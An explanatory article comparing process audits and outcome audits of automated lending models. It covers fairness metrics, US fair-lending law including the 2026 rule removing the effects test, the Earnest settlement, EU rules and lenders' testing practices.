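# Process fairness and outcome fairness in automated lending decisions

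## What do a process audit and an outcome audit each examine?

Automated lending uses a statistical model, with little or no human judgement, to decide who gets a loan and what it costs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other protected characteristics. The ban applies to decisions made by models as well as by loan officers. Lenders, regulators and outside researchers can use a process audit or an outcome audit to check whether a model treats applicants fairly.

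A process audit examines what goes into the model and how the model uses it. An outcome audit examines how the model's approvals, prices and errors differ across groups. The two audits use different evidence, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Long before machine learning, psychologists and philosophers made much the same distinction between procedural and distributive fairness. Computer scientists at first worked almost entirely on outcomes, and *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, was among the early papers to argue for judging the process as well.

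### From application to price

A lender trains its model on past borrowers. For each of them it holds a set of features (income, existing debts, length of credit history and, at some online lenders, thousands of other items) and a record of whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm works out from these records how the features relate to repayment. When a new applicant arrives, the model turns that person's features into a score, which in the simplest case is an estimated probability of repayment. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, write the score as $p(X) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X)$, where $X$ stands for the features and $Y$ equals 1 for someone who repays. The lender picks a cutoff $\delta$ and approves everyone above it:

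$$\hat{Y} = 1 \text{ if } p(X) > \delta, \quad \hat{Y} = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The training records depend on someone's decision about what counts as failing to repay, and over what period. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that a lender may have to defend that definition if a court asks for a business justification. The records are also incomplete, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The model therefore has no repayment history for applicants whom a loan officer turned away years ago.

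Approval is only half of the decision. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform that both approves and prices loans without human intervention, and they describe how it gets from risk to price. The starting point is the share of the loan that the lender expects to lose:

$$\frac{1}{P_0}\sum_t f(t)\,(P_t - R_t)$$

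Here $P_0$ is the original loan, $f(t)$ the probability of default in period $t$, $P_t$ the amount still outstanding in that period and $R_t$ the amount the lender expects to recover. If the only risk on a $10,000 loan is a 5% chance of default in the month when $7,000 is outstanding, and the lender would recover nothing, the expected loss is $350, or 3.5% of the loan. The lender also sets a target return, which rises with the expected loss on the sample curve it gave the researchers. A riskier borrower therefore pays more both to cover the larger expected loss and to give the lender a higher return for bearing it. So an error in the score can hurt even an approved borrower by raising the interest rate.

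### Three depths of process audit

The shallowest process audit is a review of the model's feature list. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test their models. One vendor said that most firms "start with a qualitative variable review", in which staff remove any protected characteristic and ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A regulator described the resulting colour-coded lists, in which red features may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. A model with no protected characteristic among its features is group-blind, and auditors can establish this without running the model or knowing any applicant's race or sex.

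Compliance staff are not the only possible judges of a feature list. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, put the question to ordinary people through online surveys and turned the answers into a number. If $D$ is the set of people asked, and $D_s$ the subset who think it fair to use feature $s$, the process fairness of a model with feature set $S$ is

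$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{s \in S} D_s\right|}{|D|},$$

the fraction of people who accept every feature in the model. Suppose that 80 people in 100 accept the use of income, 70 accept the use of postcode, and 60 accept both. A model with those two features scores 0.6. Adding a feature can never raise this score, so the measure favours short lists. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, set out two variants from the same line of work, in which respondents say whether they would accept a feature if it made the model more accurate, or if it widened the gap between groups. They also point to a weakness of all three versions: people's judgements can carry prejudices of their own, and can change.

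The auditor also tests for proxies. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected characteristic. Postcode is the usual example, because American lenders once refused to lend in neighbourhoods where people of colour lived. The simplest test is to measure how strongly a feature correlates with the protected characteristic. The lawyers and engineers whom Black and colleagues interviewed look for features "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", but this standard does not specify how high a correlation is too high. Almost any financial feature correlates with race or sex to some degree, and Kumar and colleagues observe that past enforcement generally supports lenders who use such features.

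Narrower tests try to separate a feature's link with the group from its link with repayment. In a 2007 study of credit scores, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, the Federal Reserve counted a feature as a proxy only if all of its predictive power came from its link with demographics. Such a feature would not predict repayment within a single demographic group. Under another rule, which they take from work by Bartlett and coauthors, the auditor removes whatever part of the feature reflects underlying credit risk and checks whether the remainder still correlates with race or ethnicity. Both tests examine one feature at a time. To find combinations of features that act as a proxy, an auditor can train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the features together. All of these tests require data on group membership, at least for a sample, which makes a process audit at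 this depth less convenient than reading a list of features.

The deepest kind of process audit examines the model's decision logic. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to judging a model by its input features. A model trained on a protected characteristic can end up making little use of it, and they report such a case in COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about criminal defendants. Conversely, a complex model whose features all look acceptable might count a missed payment heavily against applicants in some occupations and hardly at all against others, which a list of its features would not reveal. Wang and colleagues call a model procedurally fair when it applies the same decision logic to similar people in different groups. They check this with feature attribution, a method that divides a model's score for one applicant among the features that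 produced it. For an old-fashioned scorecard, which assigns a fixed number of points to each feature, an auditor can read the points directly.

### What an outcome audit measures

An outcome audit needs no access to the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such tests "oblivious" because they depend only on how the decision (or score), the applicant's group and repayment vary together. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the evidence is eight counts, one for each combination of group, decision and repayment. Hardt and colleagues saw needing only this data as a practical advantage, since the inner workings of commercial scores are often secret. They also saw it as a limit, and proved that situations with different causes, which people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics.

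Auditors often lack data on applicants' race and sex. Mortgage lenders must collect and report this information, but for most other credit, US rules forbid lenders to ask for it, apart from a little-used exception for self-testing. Auditors therefore infer race from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and the platform that Coots and colleagues studied inferred gender from first names. These methods estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each group, and some research suggests that studies relying on such estimates may understate racial disparities considerably.

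The plainest outcome measure is the approval gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)\right|$$

Computer scientists call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity. Lenders more often use a ratio of the same two numbers, the adverse impact ratio, with the comparison group underneath:

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)}$$

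The difference and the ratio between two groups' approval rates can give different impressions. Rates of 10% and 5% differ by five points, as do rates of 95% and 90%, but the ratio is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.95 for the second.

A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. This four-fifths rule comes from employment guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978, which treat a selection rate under four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute, and according to the National Law Review, the commission had scheduled a rule rescinding their interpretive parts for November 2026. The guidelines govern hiring, though, and lenders borrowed the threshold as a convention.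 The threshold also ignores sample size. A ratio of 0.78 might be due to chance in a sample of fifty but would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference in a sample of fifty thousand. Hurlin and colleagues would replace such thresholds with a formal test of whether the decision is statistically independent of the group, which for approval rates is the ordinary chi-squared test.

Neither the gap nor the ratio accounts for who would repay, which makes them easy to compute but hard to interpret. Coots and colleagues stress that unequal approval rates may simply reflect unequal creditworthiness. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could also approve two groups at equal rates while choosing borrowers carefully in one and carelessly in the other.

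Their alternative, equal opportunity, restricts the comparison to people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, B)$$

A stricter version, equalized odds, adds the same requirement for people who would default. Kumar and colleagues think that equal opportunity is close to the practice of American courts, which generally expect a plaintiff to compare approval rates among qualified applicants rather than all applicants. Equal opportunity best fits the intuition, but it has the least reliable data because $Y$ is unknown for anyone the lender rejected. An auditor has to estimate it, for instance from how similar people fared with other lenders.

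Calibration starts from the score. A score is calibrated if it means the same repayment rate in every group:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid p(X)=s, A) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid p(X)=s, B) = s$$

Nine in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 should repay, in both group A and group B. To check this, an auditor sorts borrowers by score and compares predicted with actual repayment in each group. Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's own score, so they built a group-blind model from the same features and tested that. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. They then used the interest rate in place of the platform's score, since the rate rises with estimated risk, and found the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An outside regulator could repeat the interest-rate check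 using only interest rates, defaults and inferred demographics.

Lenders use a looser version of this test. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that the institution compares the model's predicted default rate for each protected class with the historical rate, and considers the model low-risk if it does not make the disparity worse. Because this compares only group averages, a model can get the averages right and still misjudge large numbers of people within each group.

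These measures generally conflict when base rates differ, that is, when the share of people who would repay is not the same in each group. A lender with perfect foresight, who approved exactly the people who were going to repay, would then approve the groups at different rates, so equal approval would require mistakes. Calibration conflicts with equal errors for a less obvious reason, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned into a theorem. Let $\mu$ be a group's base rate. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals $\mu$. Now suppose that repayers have the average score $r$ in both groups, and defaulters the average score $d$. Each group must then satisfy

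$$\mu = \mu r + (1-\mu)d.$$

Two different values of $\mu$ can do so only if $r = 1$ and $d = 0$, which is perfect prediction. Credit models are far from perfect. The reconstructed model of Coots and colleagues ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer about two thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Equal opportunity alone is a weaker requirement. A lender with a calibrated score could meet it by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but the lender would then be using group membership to make the decision.

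### One model, two verdicts

An invented example shows how the two audits can reach very different results. Groups A and B have 2,000 applicants each. The lender is group-blind and knows only whether each applicant's credit history is long or short. In both groups, 95% of applicants with long histories repay. Among those with short histories, 60% repay in A and 80% in B. The lender cannot see this difference and knows only that 1,320 of the 1,800 short-history applicants, or 73.3%, repay. It requires a repayment rate of 75%, so it rejects them all.

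| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 1,400 (95% repay) | 800 (95% repay) |
| Short history | 600 (60% repay) | 1,200 (80% repay) |
| Would repay, all applicants | 1,690 (84.5%) | 1,720 (86.0%) |
| Approved | 1,400 (70%) | 800 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 1,330 (78.7%) | 760 (44.2%) |
| Rejected, though they would repay | 360 | 960 |

This model would quickly pass a feature review. Its only feature, length of history, is not a protected characteristic and has a very intuitive connection with credit. Length of history does correlate with group, since guessing "A" for every long history and "B" for every short one would be right 65% of the time. A strict reviewer might move the feature to the yellow list for that reason. But it also predicts repayment within each group, so it is not a proxy in the Federal Reserve's sense. The model has hardly any reasoning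 to inspect, and that reasoning is the same for everyone, so two applicants with equal histories get equal decisions.

The lender does badly on the outcome audit. The approval gap is 30 points and the adverse impact ratio is 0.57, well under four fifths. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the chi-squared statistic is about 364 and anything above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Group B repays at a slightly higher rate than group A, yet a member of B who would repay has a 44.2% chance of approval, against 78.7% for one in A. The theorem about conflicting measures doesn't explain this difference either, because with base rates this close the unavoidable conflict is tiny. The difference arises because a short history means something different in the two groups, and the lender's single feature averages over that distinction.

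Whether the scores appear calibrated depends on which applicants the auditor checks. Applicants with a short history receive a score of 73.3%, which is too high for group A, where 60% repay, and too low for group B, where 80% repay and would meet the lender's own threshold. An auditor who checked only the loans made under this policy would find 95% repayment in both groups and miss the problem, because the miscalibration affects only people who never got a loan.

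The pattern also appears in experimental results. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) tests a simple linear model on deliberately biased data, using an adjustable weight on the protected characteristic. At a weight of zero, the model had a nearly perfect process fairness score, but a gap in favourable decisions remained because it was already in the data. When the experimenters made the weight negative to counter that bias, the process score fell again.

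### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

People often match the two audits to a pair of concepts in American law. The first, disparate treatment, is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as charging a woman more because she is a woman. It depends on intent, so a lender who adopts a neutral-looking feature to exclude a protected group also commits it.

Disparate impact, which lawyers also call the effects test, is a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient business justification. A plaintiff has to identify the practice and show the disparity, the lender may answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the plaintiff can still prevail by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the lender refused to use. (Courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover disparate impact, although the Consumer Financial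 Protection Bureau has now taken it out of the regulation that implements the act.)

Disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond only roughly to process and outcome. A feature review will catch a lender who puts sex into the model, but a process auditor may also object to a feature that has nothing to do with any protected group because it seems irrelevant to credit, and using such a feature is not disparate treatment. A claim of disparate impact begins with outcome figures but soon becomes an argument about process. The lender in the example would respond to the ratio of 0.57 by arguing that a short history predicts default, which is a defence of a feature. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a justification for unequal lending outcomes, so much of the case would depend on how well that feature measures creditworthiness.

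Outcome measures also differ in how well they fit disparate impact doctrine. Kumar and colleagues see equal opportunity as a close fit and the family of measures that includes calibration as a poor one, since disparate impact concerns how decisions are distributed across groups, and a perfectly calibrated score can still produce very unequal decisions. Some remedies for a bad outcome audit also conflict with the prohibition on disparate treatment. If the lender in the example set a lower cutoff for group B, it would be deciding on the basis of group membership. It would approve the 960 people in B whom it now rejects even though they would repay, but it would also reverse the approval gap, to 100% in B against 70% in A.

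## Which of the two does the law require of lenders?

The lender in the example generally may not set a lower cutoff for group B alone, so the legal question is whether it may keep its single cutoff despite the 30-point approval gap. For almost fifty years, the federal regulation on credit discrimination allowed this only if the lender had a sound business reason and no comparable policy with a smaller gap. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has allowed it unless the lender intended to disadvantage group B. Outcomes are still legally relevant under American housing law, in some state enforcement and possibly in private suits over other kinds of credit. European law more directly restricts the features lenders may use, and has an equivalent of disparate impact.

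### The effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" these characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, so it covers prices as well as approvals. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011.

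Parts of Regulation B concern only the features a model uses. A statistically sound scoring model may use age, provided it never counts an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. Reviewing the model's features can show whether a lender complies with these rules. Regulation B also concerns how the model produces its decisions, because a lender that turns someone down must give the specific reasons.

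The Board brought outcomes into lending law in 1977, when it added the effects test. It relied on a report in which a Senate committee said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The committee referred them to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that an employer's neutral-looking job requirements could break employment law if they shut out Black workers and had no proven connection with the job.

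The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the notice that repealed the test, describes the old official commentary. Under that commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need "that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. In court, a disparate impact claim therefore had three steps, with the burden of proof passing from the plaintiff to the lender and back.

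In the case of the invented lender with the long-history requirement, Group B's lawyers would first point to the approval gap and name the requirement as its cause. The lender would answer that applicants with short histories repay at a rate just below the 75% it needs. That is probably a good defence, so the plaintiffs would then have to find a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose the lender could also buy records of rent payments. Among the applicants with short credit histories, 200 in group A and 700 in group B have paid their rent on time for two years, and 90% of them would repay a loan. Approving all 900 would raise the approval rate to 80% in group A and 75% in group B, and the adverse impact ratio from 0.57 to 0.94. The new borrowers would be well above the lender's threshold, and the model would still be group-blind.

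The effects test therefore regulated both features and outcomes. A gap was not illegal by itself, and a lender could keep a feature that caused one if it had no workable substitute. Regulation B did not define "as well" numerically, which left room to argue about how much accuracy or profit a lender had to give up for a smaller gap. It also did not require lenders to audit outcomes, though a lender that did not know its own figures would have had trouble preparing a defence.

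### Home loans after *Inclusive Communities*

Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Texas nonprofit complained that the state had directed too many tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black areas and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the act covers disparate impact. The majority relied heavily on the act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and read that phrase as referring to an action's consequences rather than its motive.

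The Court also limited such claims. Defendants may keep policies that serve a valid interest, and plaintiffs cannot win by showing a racial gap alone. They must also identify a policy that caused the gap, a requirement the Court called robust causality. In an automated lending case, a claim about outcomes therefore requires examining the model's features, because the plaintiff has to show which feature or cutoff produced the gap. This is easy when the model has one feature and much harder when it has hundreds.

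### The 2026 rule

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That November the CFPB proposed to drop the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the proposal unchanged and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

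The rule replaced the effects test in Regulation B with a sentence stating that the act does not provide for such a test. It also deleted a comment that neutral factors in a scoring model could be challenged under the test. A neutral feature can still be illegal if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. Regulation B therefore now covers features and intent, but no longer covers outcomes on their own.

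The CFPB also removed a lawful way for commercial lenders to respond to a poor result in an outcome audit. Under special purpose credit programmes, they could lend to a group, defined by race or sex, whose members would otherwise have been denied credit or offered worse terms. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

The CFPB defends its reading of the statute mainly by pointing to the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to consequences as well as mindset, and when that reading fits their purpose. The housing act has the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", and the law on age discrimination in employment has "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit act has no such phrase. The age law gives the CFPB some further support because it also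 contains a clause without those words. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), justices who disagreed about much else agreed that this clause does not cover disparate impact.

The housing act's own provision on home loans also lacks the phrase, which is a problem for this argument. The provision forbids lenders "to discriminate against any person" because of race, sex and so on, which is very close to the wording of the credit act, and the Court still held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court drew support from an exemption in the same part of the housing act, which allows property appraisers to consider factors other than the protected characteristics. That exemption would be unnecessary if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit act, such as the one for age in scoring models, excuse conduct that would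 otherwise be disparate treatment, so they don't similarly imply that the act covers disparate impact.

Opponents also point to another part of the credit act, which requires a court setting punitive damages to consider how far the lender's failure to comply was intentional. This implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the clause may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A simpler answer is that a lender can break the act by accident in other ways, such as by sending a defective rejection notice, so the clause would have a purpose even without the effects test.

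The act's history more clearly favours the opponents. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy group, accuses the CFPB of discarding fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Commenters on the proposal noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives such evidence little weight. The key words date from 1974, two years before the Senate report, and Congress never voted on the report.

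There is also little case law behind the fifty years of agreement. Two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact, but they barely discussed its wording, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed that it does without deciding the question. A judge who puts the text first could reasonably side with the CFPB, but would still have to explain why the almost identical words on home loans mean something different.

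The argument about wording reflects a disagreement over what outcome testing makes lenders do. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will adjust their policies to balance racial outcomes, which it thinks raises constitutional problems. Opponents replied that it had given no example of a lender doing so, and that approving one borrower does not require rejecting another. The rent records example shows how hard it is to decide whether a lender has acted on the basis of race. The improved model treats applicants with the same records alike, whatever their group, but the lender might have looked for those records only because it saw a racial gap. Someone who regards that search as a decision based on race will object to the effects test even if every resulting model is group-blind.

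State attorneys general and consumer groups also objected on practical grounds that intent is especially hard to prove against automated models. A learning algorithm sets its own weights, so perhaps nobody chose to count a feature heavily against one group. The CFPB responded that proxies and pretexts remain illegal, and that disparate-impact liability could burden developers whose models might expand access to credit.

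An outcome audit can still provide evidence under the new rule. One trade group asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the CFPB declined and left the question to the courts. It also would not confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The invented lender's ratio of 0.57 would not be enough for an effects claim under the rule, but it could support a disparate treatment claim if, for example, internal emails showed that someone had chosen the long-history requirement to keep group B out.

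Two sets of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies filed their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in federal court in Washington on 27 May. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to law, and they challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. They also object that credit law and housing law now have different standards, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026).

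The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* called the legal battle ongoing at that point.

### Where outcomes still count

The gap between credit law and housing law matters most to mortgage lenders, because a single home loan falls under both. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had regulations on disparate impact since 2013, including a burden-shifting test similar to the effects test. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove them (HUD, 2026), which would leave the standards entirely to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026).

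The California Civil Rights Department's *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule on Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) opposed HUD's proposal to remove the regulations. Removing them would make the test less predictable and weaken federal enforcement, but it would not end the liability, which comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. Whatever HUD does, a mortgage lender therefore needs to know the outcomes of its lending decisions as well as the features used to make them.

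The law is less certain for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. Private plaintiffs can still argue that the credit act covers disparate impact, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) federal courts interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. However, the act also protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith. For loans made after July 2026, a lender could raise that defence even if the plaintiff persuaded a judge that the CFPB had misread the law.

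State laws give lenders another reason to test outcomes. The CFPB relies on these laws and housing law to predict that the harm to borrowers will be limited. It expects lenders to spend less on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives, and concedes that some people may be denied credit or pay more, though it estimates neither effect. A consumer group pointed out that the CFPB predicted lower compliance costs while counting on other laws to keep lenders' behaviour much the same. The CFPB saw no contradiction, because lenders could save on federal examinations even if they changed nothing else.

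### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts has used its consumer protection law to regulate both features and outcomes. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans using automated models (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and because the case settled, no court tested the state's theory.

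The case centred on Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, a federal statistic on how often a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a subscore based on this rate. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that the subscore was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, affecting both approvals and loan terms.

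By using the Cohort Default Rate, Earnest judged applicants partly by how other people from the same college had repaid their loans. A reviewer reading a list of features could easily have approved it, because its connection with credit is obvious. The model was a scorecard with weights that people had chosen, so Earnest could have seen exactly how much the feature counted. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the company failed to test the model, or the effect of particular features, for disparate impact. It then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions, which the state considered arbitrary and unfair.

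Other allegations concerned how the company made and explained decisions. Until June 2023, it automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before considering whether they could repay. When staff rejected someone manually, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out educational features the model used. An applicant could therefore receive a reason that had little to do with the decision.

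The settlement bans the Cohort Default Rate and the rank of an applicant's school from all of Earnest's current and future models. It also requires annual fair lending tests, with extra tests after events such as a model update. Earnest must keep the features, prediction, decision and price for each application, and the repayment history of each loan it makes. These records contain most of the data required for an outcome audit. Earnest must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models.

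The settlement document gives no approval rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the alleged gap was or whether removing the two features would close it.

The CFPB's rule weakens only part of Massachusetts's approach. The state argued that using the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal credit act and therefore state law, which is now harder to argue. But it also alleged that failing to guard against unequal outcomes was itself an unfair business practice, and that claim does not depend on the federal act.

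### European rules

European law also has both kinds of rule. A Finnish decision from March 2018 shows how strictly it can limit the features a lender uses. Svea Ekonomi, a credit company, had refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. Its scoring model gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers, and it also used his place of residence. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked at his income. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order.

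The company defended its features with outcome statistics, arguing that default rates differed between the groups. The tribunal did not accept this as a reason to score an individual by group. In the two audits' terms, it enforced a process rule even though the forbidden features may have made the score more accurate. Such a rule may disadvantage women, since a group-blind model can overestimate their risk, as it did in Coots and colleagues' data.

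European Union law covers outcomes through its ban on indirect discrimination. Under directives from 2000 on race and 2004 on sex, a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This rule resembles the effects test in structure, and its necessity requirement serves much the same purpose as the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

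The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, mainly regulates which features lenders use. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Lenders must assess applicants on relevant and proportionate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not take information from social networks or use the sensitive categories of data listed in EU data protection law, such as ethnic origin, religion and health.

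Sex and language are not on that list, but a model like the Finnish one would still have trouble meeting the requirement to use financial information. The directive separately forbids discriminatory loan conditions. Applicants assessed by an automated system can also demand a clear explanation of the assessment's logic and a human review, so the directive covers how the model makes its assessment as well as which features it uses.

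The EU's AI Act will add duties concerning both features and outcomes. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take measures against them, and document how they measured any potentially discriminatory impact. The act allows them, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Lenders will have to assess the risks to the people affected before using such a system. The act sets no maximum gap between groups and does not specify which measure to use, such as approval rates or equal opportunity. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

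## Why do lenders, examiners and the public look at the features first?

Until July 2026, American lenders had legal reasons to check both the features and the outcomes of their models. Most began with the features, and some models never reached an outcome test. A feature list is ready early and takes little effort to read, and reviewers can go through it without knowing any applicant's race or sex. Those are good reasons to start there, but they are mostly about convenience. A feature review gives strong evidence only about whether the model uses a characteristic that the law forbids.

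Members of the public judge a single feature much as compliance staff do, by asking whether it seems relevant to the decision. But when researchers asked people to assess a whole credit model, most reasoned about how its decisions affected different groups.

### Inside fair lending departments

The best evidence on lenders' habits comes from interviews by Black and colleagues, who describe their work as the first empirical account of how US financial institutions test for algorithmic discrimination. They contacted more than 100 practitioners through their professional networks and referrals, and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. By main role, these were 11 engineers, 10 vendors and other outside specialists, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. Engineers talked about techniques and metrics, and lawyers about how disparate impact doctrine shaped the tests.

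Nobody in the sample worked for a small lender or a state regulator, and about two thirds of the people contacted did not take part. Participants may care more about fair lending than their colleagues do. They also had legal reasons to be careful about what they admitted, even with a promise of anonymity. The interviews took place before the CFPB dropped the effects test. The study is therefore good evidence that certain practices exist but weak evidence of how common they are.

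Every participant who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. At many firms, staff begin by rating a new model's legal risk, which is higher when the model affects customers more directly. They also carry out the feature review described earlier, with its red, yellow and green lists. Anyone who knows the lending business can read the list and judge a feature's link to credit, but measuring its correlation with a protected characteristic requires at least an estimate of each applicant's race or sex.

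Lenders then test outcomes for the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans. A lawyer said the top risk category at one institution gets "a full disparate impact analysis". Staff compute either adverse impact ratios or the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, then check whether the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Regulators never told them exactly how to do this. One engineer said any reasonable method would do, because "there is no black and white, right or wrong, answer here".

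The outcome tests also covered fewer protected characteristics than the law does. Another engineer said they mostly dealt with race and sex, and that firms had little interest in working out how to test for the others because regulators seemed satisfied. A reviewer reading a feature list can look for religion or marital status as easily as for race.

### The wall between builders and testers

Many participants described a wall between the people who build a model and the people who test it for discrimination. Only the testers have demographic data, to keep anyone from putting race or ethnicity into a model. Some firms also withhold the test results from the builders. One engineer explained that when a model did badly in the disparate impact analysis, its builders learned only that they had to change it. They could not see the analysis, so they did not know what to change.

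This arrangement helps explain why features are checked first. Builders without demographic data can read a list of features, but they cannot calculate an approval gap or the correlation between a feature and race. Until they hand the model over, they can check its fairness only by judging the features.

Some firms have begun to relax the separation between model builders and bias testing. At one institution, builders can use an automatic tool that reports some results on bias without revealing anyone's race. The institution limits how often they may run it, because with enough runs a builder could change the model slightly each time, watch how the reported bias moved, and work out which features track race. Other firms let builders run the disparate impact analysis themselves, but only after they have finished their best-performing model. Participants described the change as slow, and one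 engineer gave the separation as one reason for leaving a job.

Keeping demographic data from a model's builders provides some evidence that they did not tune it to exclude a group. But a proxy can still enter the model by accident, and builders who cannot see race will not notice that a feature is correlated with it.

### Writing for the examiner

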